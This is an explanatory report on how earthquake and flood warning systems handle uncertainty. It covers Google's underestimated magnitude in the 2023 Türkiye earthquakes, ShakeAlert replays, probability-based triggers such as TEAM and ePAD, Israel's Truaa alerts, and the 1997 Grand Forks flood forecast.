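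## The 2023 Türkiye earthquakes: phone alerts that rested on a magnitude far too low

When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 04:17 on 6 February 2023, while most people were asleep, Google's phone-based warning system never estimated its magnitude above 4.9. The earthquake released about 22,000 times as much energy as that estimate implied. This problem differs from ShakeAlert's main difficulty, which is that shaking departs from a roughly correct prediction.

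### From a phone's motion sensor to an alarm

Android phones can detect earthquakes with their accelerometer, the sensor that rotates the picture when someone turns the phone. According to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a phone that is plugged in and lying still checks this sensor for the sudden change that an earthquake wave makes. If it finds one, it sends the readings and a rough location to Google's servers. The servers compare reports from many phones and declare an earthquake once a possible source fits the reports with enough confidence.

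This confidence test addresses the problem behind ShakeAlert's false alert in Nevada, and it seems to work well. Google's researchers counted three false alerts among the first 1,279 events, according to a *Science* news story reprinted in UNDEF's *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*. But once the servers have declared an earthquake, they use a single best estimate of the magnitude to calculate the expected shaking at each distance, using the same relations as ShakeAlert.

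The system uses the same two alerts, with the same thresholds, as Android phones do for ShakeAlert. BeAware, the quiet alert for expected intensity 3 or 4, stays silent if the owner has switched on Do Not Disturb. TakeAction, the loud alert for 5 or more, fills the screen and sounds an alarm whatever the settings. The magnitude estimate therefore determines both how far the alerts reach and whether they can wake anyone.

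### Two earthquakes in nine hours

The first estimate came 7.1 seconds after the rupture began, and the quiet alerts reached phones within 64 km, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. A second large earthquake followed about nine hours later. The table combines Neowin's magnitudes with the alert counts in the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. It also includes Google's later simulation of the first earthquake with revised software.

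| | True magnitude | Estimated magnitude | TakeAction alerts | BeAware alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First earthquake | 7.8 | 4.5, rising to 4.9 | 469 | about 500,000 |
| Second earthquake | 7.5 | 6.1, rising to 6.3 | 8,158 | just under 4 million |
| First earthquake, simulated again | 7.8 | 4.6, rising to 7.4 | 10 million | 67 million |

The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. BBC reporters spent months in the region looking for anyone who had received a TakeAction alert before the first earthquake, and found nobody. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well". Two years later, it published its account of the failure.

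Google's researchers found three faults. The software accepted new estimates for only ten seconds after the first detection, although the rupture went on for about 80 seconds. Many of the phones had noisy sensors and triggered late. The BeAware alerts also made phones vibrate, so phones that had just received a warning could no longer measure the shaking. The software now accepts updates for 30 seconds, accounts for each phone's sensor noise, and doesn't make phones vibrate while they are measuring. The ten-second limit was meant to prevent false alerts, because each further update is another chance for a few stray readings to inflate the magnitude and trigger alerts across a huge area.

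The simulated 10 million TakeAction alerts would have given up to 35 seconds of warning. The simulation is weak evidence about how the system would perform in the next large earthquake, because Google tested the changes on the earthquake that had prompted them. Replaying one very large earthquake also can't show how often the longer window would make the software overestimate small ones. Even with the changes, the first magnitude estimate was 4.6, and the software took 24 seconds to reach 7.4. By then the damaging S-waves, moving at about 3.5 km a second, would have travelled about 80 km. People closer than that could have had a useful alarm only if an earlier, lower estimate had triggered it.

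### The same earthquake through ShakeAlert's software

Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*. They fed recordings from Turkish seismic stations through ShakeAlert's EPIC algorithm, configured exactly as it runs in the United States, and added realistic delivery delays taken from the MyShake app.

EPIC issued its first alert after 4.6 seconds, with a magnitude of 5.6. The estimate peaked at 6.7 after 12.6 seconds, well below the actual 7.8. EPIC treats an earthquake as a point and uses at most four seconds of P-wave data from each station, so it missed the later growth as the rupture spread along more than 300 km of fault.

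The replay shows that Google's error had two parts. The rupture began with a section of about magnitude 6.8, which EPIC tracked well. Within 13 seconds, good instruments could support an estimate about 1.8 units above Google's highest, so that part of the error came from failing to measure shaking that had already happened. The remaining 1.1 units came from growth that EPIC also missed. Phone-based systems are not the only ones that start low. In an earlier replay, ShakeAlert's FinDer algorithm gave 4.4 after seven seconds. By 18 seconds, however, FinDer's estimate had passed EPIC's peak, while Google's stayed at 4.9.

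EPIC's magnitude estimate of 6.7 was good enough when the alert threshold was low. When alerts went to every place where the software predicted an intensity of at least 3 or 4, nearly all the simulated users who later experienced intensity 7 or more received one. With a threshold of 5, 52% of those at intensity 7 received no alert. Antakya, a city near the far end of the rupture, suffered intensity 9 or more. At the lower thresholds, it would have had roughly 25 to 35 seconds of warning before the S-waves, and at one station in the city the strongest shaking came 64 seconds after the simulated alert. At a threshold of 5, the city would have received no alert. Overall, Marcou and colleagues estimated up to 20 seconds of warning in areas of intensity 6 and above.

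Lower thresholds would not have given people close to the epicenter more warning. Gaziantep, a city of two million, would have had about five seconds of warning at any of the three thresholds. In the second earthquake, where stations were sparser, the first alert took over ten seconds, and about 30% of the alerts to people who experienced shaking of intensity 8 or more came too late.

Google already used a low threshold for its BeAware alerts, which it sent wherever it expected intensity 3, but those notifications would not wake people. Had it sent the alarm to the whole BeAware area, about half a million phones would have sounded instead of 469. Phones in Antakya, more than 130 km from the epicenter, would still have been silent, because a low threshold could make up for a magnitude estimate of 6.7 but not for one of 4.9.

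### How wide would a distribution have had to be?

Whether Google's alerts would have worked better with a full distribution than with a single magnitude depends on the distribution, as a rough calculation for someone 100 km from the epicenter shows. ShakeAlert's relations give a median intensity at that distance of 3.5 for a magnitude of 5.6 and 4.5 for a magnitude of 6.7. Extrapolating linearly gives about 2.9 for a magnitude of 4.9. Strong shaking begins at an intensity of 5.5, and the scatter at individual sites has a standard deviation of at least 0.75.

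The calculation can treat the magnitude estimate in three ways. The first takes it as exact. The second allows for normally distributed errors. Stogaitis (2025) reports in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that the median error of Google's first estimates was 0.50 three years earlier, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.74. The third assumes that the rupture may still be growing and that its first seconds show only the minimum final size. The probabilities of larger sizes then follow the usual frequencies, with a tenth as many earthquakes for each additional unit of magnitude.

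| Estimated magnitude | Taken as exact | With normal errors | Possibly still growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 (Google's highest) | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 6.7 (EPIC's highest) | 9% | 16% | 23% |

Each figure is the chance of strong shaking 100 km away. At the edge of a TakeAction area, that chance is about 9%, assuming the same scatter. A narrow distribution around magnitude 4.9 would therefore have failed just as the point estimate did, and so would one as wide as the spread of the system's past errors. Those errors came mostly from moderate earthquakes, which greatly outnumber large ones, so they gave little information about errors of three magnitude units.

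Allowing for growth more than doubles the chance of strong shaking at 6.7. At 4.9 it leaves the chance below even the 1% at which someone might sensibly take cover. For the chance of strong shaking to reach 9%, the distribution would have needed to put almost a one in five chance on a magnitude of 7.8, and for it to reach 1%, about one in fifty. The usual frequencies give roughly one in 800. The true danger was higher in places like Antakya, which lay far from the epicenter but close to the fault, so a good distribution would have to cover the length of the rupture too. A reading of 4.9 would have triggered the alarm only if the distribution gave a growing rupture far more weight than past frequencies justify, and that much weight would also have triggered it for hundreds of earthquakes that stopped growing.

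Better evidence from the first seconds might justify more weight in the right cases. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) describes Earthquake Network, a separate app that people choose to install. The app detected the same earthquake from just 20 phones and sent its alert 12.8 seconds after the rupture began. It estimates magnitude from the phones' median acceleration over a few seconds, using a relationship fitted to past earthquakes. It warned of strong shaking out to 141 km, and some users who then experienced intensity 9 or above had up to 58 seconds of warning.

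Finazzi and colleagues accept that such readings cannot accurately measure an earthquake that is still developing, but they argue that the early shaking is stronger, on average, in earthquakes that end up large. Seismologists disagree about this, and some studies of distant recordings have not confirmed it. The app's approach also produced many needless alerts. Of about 63,500 users alerted, 98% were in an outer ring for mild shaking, which extended 3,506 km from the epicenter, beyond London.

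If Finazzi and colleagues are right, a falsely low reading is doubly harmful, because it lowers the current estimate and also counts as evidence that the earthquake will stay small. Google's software would have needed to allow for the possibility that its phones were measuring badly. Two signs of this were the late triggers from noisy phones and the ten-second cut-off, which would have stopped a distribution from updating just as it stopped the single estimate.

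### Marmara and Venezuela after the changes

On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul, tested the revised software. Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, report that it detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and estimated the magnitude at 4.83. The estimate passed 5.0 within another four seconds, which set off the first TakeAction alert. It reached 6.04 after 17 seconds. More than 16 million phones received alerts. Of the people in the area where the shaking could be felt, 90% lived where a BeAware alert arrived in time, with a median warning of 56 seconds.

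TakeAction, the louder alert, covered only about 117,000 of the roughly eight million people who experienced shaking of intensity 5 or more, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had arrived. Nearly all the TakeAction alerts that were issued in time covered open sea. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to the low magnitude estimate, and they acknowledge that at night the BeAware alerts would mostly have failed to wake people.

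But unlike in 2023, the final estimate was only 0.16 magnitude units too low, which lowers the predicted intensity by about 0.15 on ShakeAlert's relations. That could matter if it left a city just outside the alert area. But the trigger would have missed many people even with the right magnitude. If Google rounds intensities as ShakeAlert does, a place just outside the TakeAction area has almost an even chance of intensity 5 shaking. Either a probability trigger or a lower threshold would have extended the alarm to many more people, but neither could have recovered the seconds lost while the estimate climbed.

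More alarms would mean more needless ones, and the Marmara survey offers some evidence of how people react to needless alarms. Users who felt no shaking were more likely than others to say they would trust the alerts less, but only 398 of them said so, while 1,022 said their trust had not changed. Google put the questions inside the alert, so people who had already turned alerts off could not answer. The alert was also a notification at lunchtime, which is easier to forgive than a siren at four in the morning.

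A larger test came on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela about 39 seconds apart and killed more than 2,000 people. Google's software treated them as a single large event and widened the alert area as its estimate grew, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela’s quakes* (2026). Nearly 1.4 million of the alerts were TakeAction alarms, compared with 469 in the first Turkish earthquake. A screenshot described in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) gave the magnitude as 6.2 to a user about 340 km away, so at least one alert was based on an estimate still a full unit too low. The number of people who received an alarm before strong shaking reached them would be a better measure of whether the changes worked than the number of alarms sent.

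## Earthquake warning systems designed to trigger on a probability

ShakeAlert and Google's system both calculate one best estimate of the shaking at each place and compare it with a fixed level. Researchers have also designed systems that start from a probability. A neural network called TEAM estimates how likely the shaking at each place is to exceed a chosen level. Another system, ePAD, uses an estimate of that kind to determine whether a particular user, such as a lift operator, should act now or wait for more data.

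### From raw recordings to a distribution

ShakeAlert estimates an earthquake's magnitude and location, then enters them into a ground-motion equation. TEAM, described in *The Transformer Earthquake Alerting Model* (Münchmeyer, Bindi and colleagues, 2021), instead takes the raw recordings and coordinates of up to 25 stations and directly outputs a predictive distribution for the peak ground acceleration at any place the user names.

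The network has three parts. The first, a convolutional network, looks for patterns anywhere in a station's recording and condenses them into a list of numbers. The second, a transformer (the design also used in language models), combines the lists from all the stations and weights them according to their relevance to the place in question. It accepts any number of stations up to the limit, so operators can add or lose stations without rebuilding the model. The third part produces five normal distributions for each place and adds them together with weights:

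p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + … + w₅N(x; μ₅, σ₅)

Here x is the peak shaking, and each normal distribution N has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mixture can be lopsided or have two peaks, which is useful when the first seconds of data fit both a small earthquake and the start of a large one. Its spread also changes from one forecast to the next, so a fixed threshold on the best estimate could not replace a threshold on the probability.

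During training, the software adjusts the network to raise the probability it gave to the shaking that the stations later recorded. A confident, wrong forecast incurs a heavy penalty, so the network has to get the spread right as well as the center. In each round, the software hides a random set of stations and everything recorded after a random moment, which trains the network to forecast from partial data. It also repeats large earthquakes because there are few of them. Münchmeyer and colleagues trained ten copies of the network and averaged their distributions to improve calibration.

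The largest Italian earthquake in the training data had a magnitude of 6.1, but the test year, 2016, included one of 6.5. Münchmeyer and colleagues therefore added 77 shallow Japanese earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.2 to the training data, shifting the station coordinates to Italy. This raised a combined accuracy score for the strongest shaking by more than 20 points out of 100.

### Two thresholds, tested in Japan and Italy

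A TEAM user sets two thresholds, a level of shaking (such as 10%g) and a probability (α). The system sends an alert when the probability of exceeding that level of shaking passes α. The shaking level is the damage threshold, and α should be the user's cost-loss ratio, so a single forecast can serve a hospital and a factory with different needs. Münchmeyer and colleagues imagine users adjusting both thresholds with sliders.

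They tested TEAM against two simpler methods on Japanese earthquakes from 2013 to 2018 and Italian ones from 2016. The source-based method estimates a magnitude from the P-waves and uses a ground-motion equation, much as ShakeAlert's EPIC does. The propagation-based method, adapted from a Japanese algorithm called PLUM, alerts a place once any station within 20 km (15 km in Italy) has recorded the chosen level of shaking. It does not forecast the source. The table shows the results for 10%g, roughly intensity 6. Precision is the share of alerts followed by strong shaking, and recall is the share of strongly shaken sites that received an alert in time.

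| Method | Precision, Japan | Recall, Japan | Precision, Italy | Recall, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAM | 50% | 60% | 50% | 46% |
| Source-based | 27% | 36% | 39% | 38% |
| Propagation-based | 18% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Equation given the final magnitude and location | 44% | 46% | 64% | 57% |

TEAM beat the source-based method even though Münchmeyer and colleagues gave that method the true epicenter, which no real system would have. The propagation-based method slightly outperformed TEAM only for shaking above 20%g in Italy.

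The last row is a benchmark that no system could achieve in real time. In Japan, TEAM did better than an equation that already had the right magnitude and location. In their simulation of a perfect system, Minson and colleagues treated the scatter around such an equation's predictions as irreducible. The Japanese result suggests that a model can reduce some of this scatter by using more of the recording and learning how the ground responds at each site, though the Italian result does not support this.

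These figures are stronger evidence for TEAM's forecasts than for its trigger. The source-based method also produced a probability and had its own best α, so both methods used the same kind of trigger. Testing the trigger separately would require comparing alerts based on TEAM's probability with alerts based on a well-chosen threshold for TEAM's median.

The table is also of limited use to most users because of how α was chosen. Münchmeyer and colleagues picked the value that best balanced precision and recall, which for TEAM in Japan fell from 60% for light shaking to 30% for very strong shaking. By the cost-loss rule, those values suit someone whose protective action costs 30% to 60% of the loss it prevents. Someone who only has to get under a desk should act at a probability nearer 1%, but the lowest α tested was 5%.

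A lower α also gives more warning time, because the probability climbs as data arrive and passes 0.2 before it passes 0.5. At 10%g, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.2 added an average of 2.3 seconds in Japan and 1.2 seconds in Italy. With the source-based method, the same change added only 1.1 seconds in Japan and 0.1 seconds in Italy. Two seconds is enough to stop some lifts at a floor, but the test assumed that data and alerts travel instantly.

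### Calibration, and an earthquake outside the record

TEAM's probabilities were well calibrated overall, and slightly better than those of the source-based method, but TEAM was overconfident about shaking above 20%g in Italy. Münchmeyer and colleagues suspect that the Japanese earthquakes borrowed for training caused the overconfidence, and accept it because those earthquakes improved accuracy. There was little data for judging calibration at this level of shaking. Only 82 recordings in the Italian test year exceeded 20%g, and they came from 20 earthquakes, so many were not independent.

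The magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 was a much harder test. It was part of the training data in the main Japanese experiment. Münchmeyer and colleagues trained another version of their model without any earthquakes from 2011 and tested it on that year. Twenty seconds after the first P-wave arrived, this version still seriously underestimated both the strength of the shaking and the area affected. The source-based method did worse. The propagation-based method, which uses no probabilities, gave the largest number of correct warnings, but they came late, and it also gave some false ones.

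Part of the problem was that the earthquake's largest movement did not begin until about 20 seconds after the start, and TEAM uses at most 25 seconds of data. The other part was the training data. To compensate for the rarity of large earthquakes, the training software repeated them, but only 1.5 times as often for each additional unit of magnitude. A magnitude 9 earthquake would therefore appear about five times as often as any single magnitude 5 earthquake, although magnitude 5 earthquakes are some ten thousand times more common. With the 2011 earthquake removed, the training data had nothing of comparable size to repeat, and Münchmeyer and colleagues point out that records worldwide contain almost no earthquakes that large.

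A probability trigger is only as reliable as its estimate of the far end of the distribution, where data are scarcest. Suppose a model's median for some town is 2%g. The chance of exceeding 20%g is then about 0.05% if the scatter is a factor of two, and about 5% if it is a factor of four. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 1% should ignore the first forecast and act on the second, but nobody can tell from the records of ordinary earthquakes which scatter applies to a magnitude 9. Lowering the probability threshold α does not solve this, because the user would have to set it below 0.05% to respond to the first forecast, and would then get alerts for almost everything.

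Standard scores can also hide the failure. TEAM's overall score for 2011 was better than in the main test because that year also included many large aftershocks. Münchmeyer and colleagues suggest training on simulated earthquakes and using longer recordings. The Tohoku results also suggest running a simple propagation-based trigger alongside the model as a safeguard. It would give short warnings, but it responds to shaking that stations have already measured, so it does not depend on the model's training data including such an earthquake.

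### Newer models, and what is in operation

Later work has mostly adapted the design to other places. *An Attention-based Framework with Multistation Information for Earthquake Early Warnings* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar network for Taiwan and Japan. It learns a correction for each station, and one version outputs a Gaussian mixture and alerts when the probability of exceeding a set level of shaking passes a threshold. Taiwan's National Central University has developed TT-SAM, another network similar to TEAM, with funding from the national weather agency. In the university's *透過CNN擷取地震波特徵 中央大學打造新一代AI地震預警系統* (2024), the developers report that TT-SAM estimates county intensities three seconds after the first station responds, with over 90% accuracy. That figure is weak evidence of how well it predicts rare strong shaking, since a model can score well by being right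 about the many places that hardly shake.

Models from 2025 and 2026 have made other improvements. *An Interpretable and Domain-Informed Real-Time Hybrid Earthquake Early Warning* (2025) predicts response spectra, which describe how strongly buildings of different heights and stiffnesses would move. This is more useful to a building's owner than a prediction of ground motion. In *SeisMamba*, Yeo, Higgins and colleagues (2026) estimate magnitude from a single station and process 32 recordings in about half a millisecond, three times faster than transformer models. But they score the model on the error of a single best estimate, which doesn't help users who need to know the range of uncertainty.

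None of these models appears to control public alerts yet. TT-SAM's developers hoped in 2024 that the national system would adopt it, but the June 2026 newsletter of the earthquake research center TEC (2026) still featured it as a research result. Lin, Hsiao and colleagues report that Taiwan's weather agency does use neural networks in its warning system, but to tell real seismic waves from false ones.

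Taiwan's official trigger still uses point estimates. *Magnitude determination for earthquake early warning using P-alert low-cost sensors* (2025) reports that in April 2024 the Central Weather Administration's software estimated a magnitude 7.4 earthquake near Hualien at 6.8, so the Taipei area got no alert. Five months later the agency changed its rule. Phones now receive alerts where the expected intensity is at least 4 on Taiwan's scale and the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0, or where the expected intensity is at least 3 and the estimated magnitude is at least 6.5 (Central Weather Administration, *交通部中央氣象署地震災防告警細胞廣播訊息(PWS)新增發布條件*, 2024). An estimate of 6.8 would now trigger alerts wherever the expected intensity is at least 3. The agency cited the long shaking and strong effect on tall buildings, but the change also makes some allowance for large earthquakes that the software underestimates.

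When Wu, Beck and Heaton wrote *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications* in 2012, they expected California's ShakeAlert system to send its users a probability distribution for an earthquake's magnitude, location and starting time. They designed ePAD (earthquake probability-based automated decision-making), which uses this distribution to choose automated actions. ShakeAlert sends a median instead, so its users lack the input that ePAD requires.

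### Stopping a lift now or a second later

ePAD compares the expected benefit of an action with its expected cost for one user. In the simplest case this is the cost-loss rule, but the probability is of harm at the user's own site, which depends on the building as well as the ground. The critical probability varies greatly between users. For an alarm in a four-story office building, Wu and colleagues assumed that a collapse would kill 20 people and that a needless evacuation would cost as much as a fifth of a life. Their method then sounds the alarm when the probability of collapse passes just 0.6%. They chose the example to test the method and note that people in a real earthquake should take cover instead of running outside.

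Wu (2014), in *Future of Earthquake Early Warning*, extended the method to lifts, and added the time left before strong shaking arrives. Time matters in two ways. A lift that is still moving when the shaking starts may trap its passengers, so the benefit of stopping falls as the seconds run out. But while there is time to spare, the system can wait for the next update, which may show that it does not need to stop the lift at all. ePAD therefore stops the lift only if

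(chance of finishing in time × chance of harm × loss prevented) − cost of stopping > value of waiting.

Wu estimates the value of waiting by assuming that the next update, one second later, will reveal the shaking exactly. The system would then stop the lift only if stopping was worthwhile and there was still time.

The example below uses Wu's settings for a tower of 20 to 30 floors. The lift needs two seconds to reach a floor and open its doors. Passengers are in danger if the building's acceleration exceeds 0.5g, and the building typically amplifies ground motion by a factor of about 2.3. Stopping costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100, so the critical probability is 30%. Suppose the forecast ground acceleration is 0.25g, uncertain by a factor of two, which makes the chance of danger about 57%. Only the expected time left, which is uncertain by about 20%, changes between rows of the table.

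| Expected time left | Value of stopping now | Value of waiting a second | ePAD's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 27 | 33 | Wait |
| 3 seconds | 26 | 18 | Stop at the nearest floor |
| 2 seconds | −0.5 | 0.8 | Too late for a normal stop |

With four seconds left, the system has a 92% chance of completing the stop even if it waits another second. Waiting is the better choice, even though the chance of danger is nearly twice the critical level, because in over a third of cases the update would show that the lift can keep running. With three seconds left, that 92% chance drops to 50%, so the system should act. With two seconds left, the lift has only a 50% chance of reaching a floor, which is too low to make the attempt worthwhile, and Wu's fallback is to stop the lift wherever it is.

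The Caltech chapter on early warning recommended waiting until the time left equals the time the action takes. In this example, that would mean waiting until two seconds were left, which would catch half of the lifts between floors. When the arrival time is uncertain, the user needs a safety margin, and ePAD can calculate it.

The same calculation shows that greater uncertainty about the shaking can justify acting on a lower best estimate, but that it also favors waiting when there is plenty of time, because there is more to learn from the next update.

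Wu acknowledges that no real update could reveal the shaking exactly, so the method makes waiting look better than it is. In the example, waiting with four seconds left is the right choice only if the update brings at least a quarter of the benefit that perfect information would. Wu's remedy is to set the software to assume that updates come less often than they do. If it assumed three seconds between updates, it would stop the lift immediately. Wu also suggests that users adjust the critical probability until the system behaves as they want. That is practical, but a user who adjusts both settings this way is again choosing a threshold by judgment, which the cost-benefit calculation was meant to replace.

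Other inputs, such as the shutdown limit, can matter more than how a system treats uncertainty. The limit of 0.5g comes from a California rule on when a sensor must shut a lift down, while Japanese rules use 0.08g to 0.15g. In Wu's simulations of magnitude 5 to 8 earthquakes on part of the San Andreas Fault, a lift in a downtown Los Angeles tower never stopped under the California limit but did stop for the larger earthquakes under the Japanese limits.

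Wu also tested a probability trigger against real damage, using 1,253 bridges in northern California. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake severely damaged 57 of them. Even with the earthquake's exact magnitude and location, closing the bridges whose probability of extensive damage passed a threshold did only slightly better than closing bridges at random. The probabilities did little to distinguish the bridges that would be badly damaged from the rest. Wu attributes this to uncertainty in predicting both the shaking and each bridge's strength, and to the decision to treat every bridge separately.

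### Injuries from early alerts and from late ones

A lift operator can put a price on an interrupted service, but the harm from a public alert includes injuries to people who trip or fall as they rush to safety. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* estimates that harm for Truaa, Israel's national warning system. It compares urgent alerts, sent while the magnitude is still very uncertain, with later alerts that are more likely to be necessary.

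Israel has unusual evidence about the harm alerts can cause, because its people have often had to run for shelter during missile attacks. *Truaa Earthquake Early Warning System for Israel* uses records of needless injuries after missile alerts to estimate the harm from people's reactions to earthquake alerts. The researchers also measured Truaa's errors over two years of operation and applied them to the earthquakes of 2010 to 2020 to see which alerts the system would have sent. They found that urgent alerts would lead to much less injury than delayed ones. A survey after the Turkish earthquakes of February 2023 also found that the Israeli public preferred urgent alerts, even uncertain ones. The researchers recommend considering a lower magnitude threshold.

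Injury rates from missile sirens in Israel are better evidence than the assumption that a false alert only takes up the time people spend under a desk. But those rates may not carry over to earthquakes. Someone who drops to the floor beside a desk probably won't fall, as people can on the stairs when they run to a shelter. On the other hand, Israelis have practiced for missile sirens, and might react less safely to an alarm they have never heard.

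The study also covers only alerts for real earthquakes. An explosion triggered Israel's first public alert, on 26 October 2024. *Earthquake early-warning alert in Israel due to a 370-ton explosion*, by Schardong, Kurzon and colleagues, describes how the army set off 370 tons of explosives in southern Lebanon, equivalent to a magnitude 3.6 earthquake, and within four seconds Truaa identified a magnitude 5.2 earthquake about 25 km from the true site. More than a million people received the alert, according to *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, by Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner.

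Truaa triggers on a point estimate. The Media Line's *Earthquake Alerts To Begin at 4.5 Magnitude, Israel’s Home Front Command Says* gives the thresholds as magnitude 4.5 for a local alert and 6 for a national one. The estimate of 5.2 was well above the local threshold, so allowing for a modest error in magnitude would probably not have stopped the alert. To stop it, the software would have needed, as in Nevada, a separate estimate of the chance that the signal came from an earthquake.

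## Flood forecasts in Grand Forks in 1997 and Bangladesh in 2020

River floods build over days or weeks, so people have time to decide how to respond to a forecast. In 1997 the US National Weather Service gave Grand Forks, North Dakota, a single number for the height of a coming flood, and the city prepared for roughly that height. In 2020 a United Nations fund released aid for Bangladesh before the river peaked, because the forecast probability of flooding had reached a threshold agreed in advance.

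### A forecast of 49 feet

The Red River runs north between Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. After a winter of record snow, the National Weather Service issued an outlook on 27 February 1997 with two possible crests, 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49.0 feet if a normal amount did. The record crest, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet. The outlook stayed at 49 feet for more than six weeks, and then the forecasts rose quickly, according to a timetable the agency published.

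| Date | River level (feet) | Forecast crest (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| 14 April | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| 16 April, afternoon | 48.4 | 50.0 to 50.5 |
| 17 April, evening | 50.9 | 51.5 to 52.0 |
| 18 April, morning | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| 18 April, evening | 52.6 | about 54.0 |

Levees on both sides of the river failed on 18 April, and the river crested at 54.35 feet. According to FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), 90% of the city's 52,500 residents evacuated and the flood damaged 83% of its homes. The National Weather Service's *North Central US Flooding Red River Basin April1997* (1998) reports about $3.6 billion in damage in the two cities and no deaths directly caused by the flood.

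FEMA gives the levees' height as 52 feet, made up of 49 feet of levee and 3 feet of freeboard, the spare height that engineers add for safety. But MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009) puts it at a little over 51 feet. The levees gave way at river levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet.

On 3 April the river model indicated a crest well below the 49-foot outlook, but the forecasters were reluctant to lower their figure. A blizzard that began two days later brought one to three inches of precipitation. The forecasters kept citing 49 feet for another week while they worked out how much the blizzard had added, and many residents took the unchanged number to mean that the storm had added nothing.

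Most of the final error came from converting the river's flow into a height. Forecasters do this with a rating curve, which is fitted to past measurements of flow and river level at the same spot. On 14 April they predicted a peak flow of 110,000 cubic feet per second, about a third more than the 82,000 recorded in 1979. The curve did not go that high, so the software extrapolated without explicitly warning the forecaster. A later analysis in the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* attributes about 3.8 feet of error mainly to the bridges between the two cities and to the river's very gentle slope, which lets the same flow occur at different river levels. The US Army Corps of Engineers had a draft curve, drawn to design a levee, that turned out to be more accurate, but it saw no reason to trust that curve over the official one until the flood had passed the old record.

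The weather service raised its forecasts as it realised that the curve was wrong. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* describes how this "stair-stepping" led crews to keep adding one more foot to the emergency levees until it was too late to shift their effort to critical buildings or to neighborhoods on higher ground. If each forecast had made full use of the evidence, the next revision should have been about as likely to go down as up. Several rises in a row were therefore a sign that the forecasts were probably still too low.

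### What "plus or minus 9 feet" would have meant

Many retellings of the Grand Forks flood give the forecast a margin of error. Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise* (2016), a blog post on Nate Silver's 2012 book of that name, gives the forecast as "49 feet +/- 9". The 9-foot margin seems to have spread from Silver's book. The weather service's own accounts of its outlooks and forecasts don't include it, and its primary source remains unidentified. The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) states that none of the forecasts included a numerical measure of uncertainty, and gives the typical error in earlier floods as 10%, or about 5 feet.

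A margin of 9 feet could be a range meant to include the crest 95% of the time, or one standard deviation, which would include it about two thirds of the time. The table gives the chance of overtopping under each interpretation, assuming normally distributed errors centered on 49 feet. The last row counts how often the river exceeded the outlook by at least as much as overtopping would require, in the 11 years from 1980 to 1996 for which the weather service lists an outlook at East Grand Forks.

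| | Levees hold 51 feet | Levees hold 52 feet |
|---|---|---|
| ±9 feet as a 95% range | 33% | 26% |
| ±9 feet as one standard deviation | 41% | 37% |
| Earlier outlooks beaten by that much | 2 of 11 (18%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Silver's own estimate was 35%. His book, as quoted in Chicago magazine, gives the height of the levees as 51 feet, while an article by him, excerpted in Curry (2012), *The weatherman is not a moron*, gives the same chance with levees of 52 feet. The first reading of the margin fits the record better, because 9 feet is twice the typical miss (the root mean square) of 4.5 feet in those 11 years. It is also close to the two largest misses, 9.2 feet in 1985 and 9.0 feet in 1994. But in both years the river stayed far below the outlook, which is why the simple count in the last row gives lower chances than the bell curve.

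Eleven years are too few to choose between 9% and 26%, because one case in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 40%. None of the 11 floods had reached the height at which the rating curve ended, so the record of past errors could not include the error that mattered most. This is an example of distribution shift, in which a forecaster faces cases unlike those used to estimate the uncertainty.

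Even the lowest of these estimates would have justified a great deal of spending. A one in 11 chance of losing $3.6 billion is an expected loss of about $330 million, and a 26% chance is one of more than $900 million. These figures overstate the case for action, because emergency levees can fail before water reaches the top, and no amount of sandbagging was certain to save both cities. The Corps alerted its crews on 16 April to raise the levees to 54 feet, which would still have been a few inches too low. With a typical error of 4.5 feet, a forecaster could have said that the river had a one in ten chance of going above 54.8 feet, and levees built to that height would have been just high enough if they had held.

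### Who misread the forecast

The 49-foot outlook was roughly a median. In six of the 12 years from 1980 to 1997 that had an outlook for East Grand Forks, the river equalled or exceeded that year's outlook. Yet many people took the two published numbers, 47.5 and 49, as the lowest and highest levels the river might reach. *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes interviews used in the political scientist Roger Pielke's study of the flood. Some local decision-makers had thought 49 feet was exact, and others had thought it was the maximum. Those who allowed for error put it at anything from 1 to 6 feet. On 8 April the *Grand Forks Herald* reported that experts were still forecasting a maximum crest of 49 feet.

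The 49-foot forecast was more reassuring because residents remembered 1979, when the weather service had also forecast 49 feet, had been right to within 0.2 feet, and the city had survived. Forecasters saw an outlook just above the old record as an urgent warning, but many residents took it to mean that they were ready.

Silver blames the forecasters, who later told researchers they had feared the public would lose confidence if they conveyed any uncertainty. The weather service's review found that their products and briefings generally did include qualifications in words, but that users still thought the forecasts were more precise than they were. Both accounts can be true, because a caution in words doesn't help an engineer choose a levee's height.

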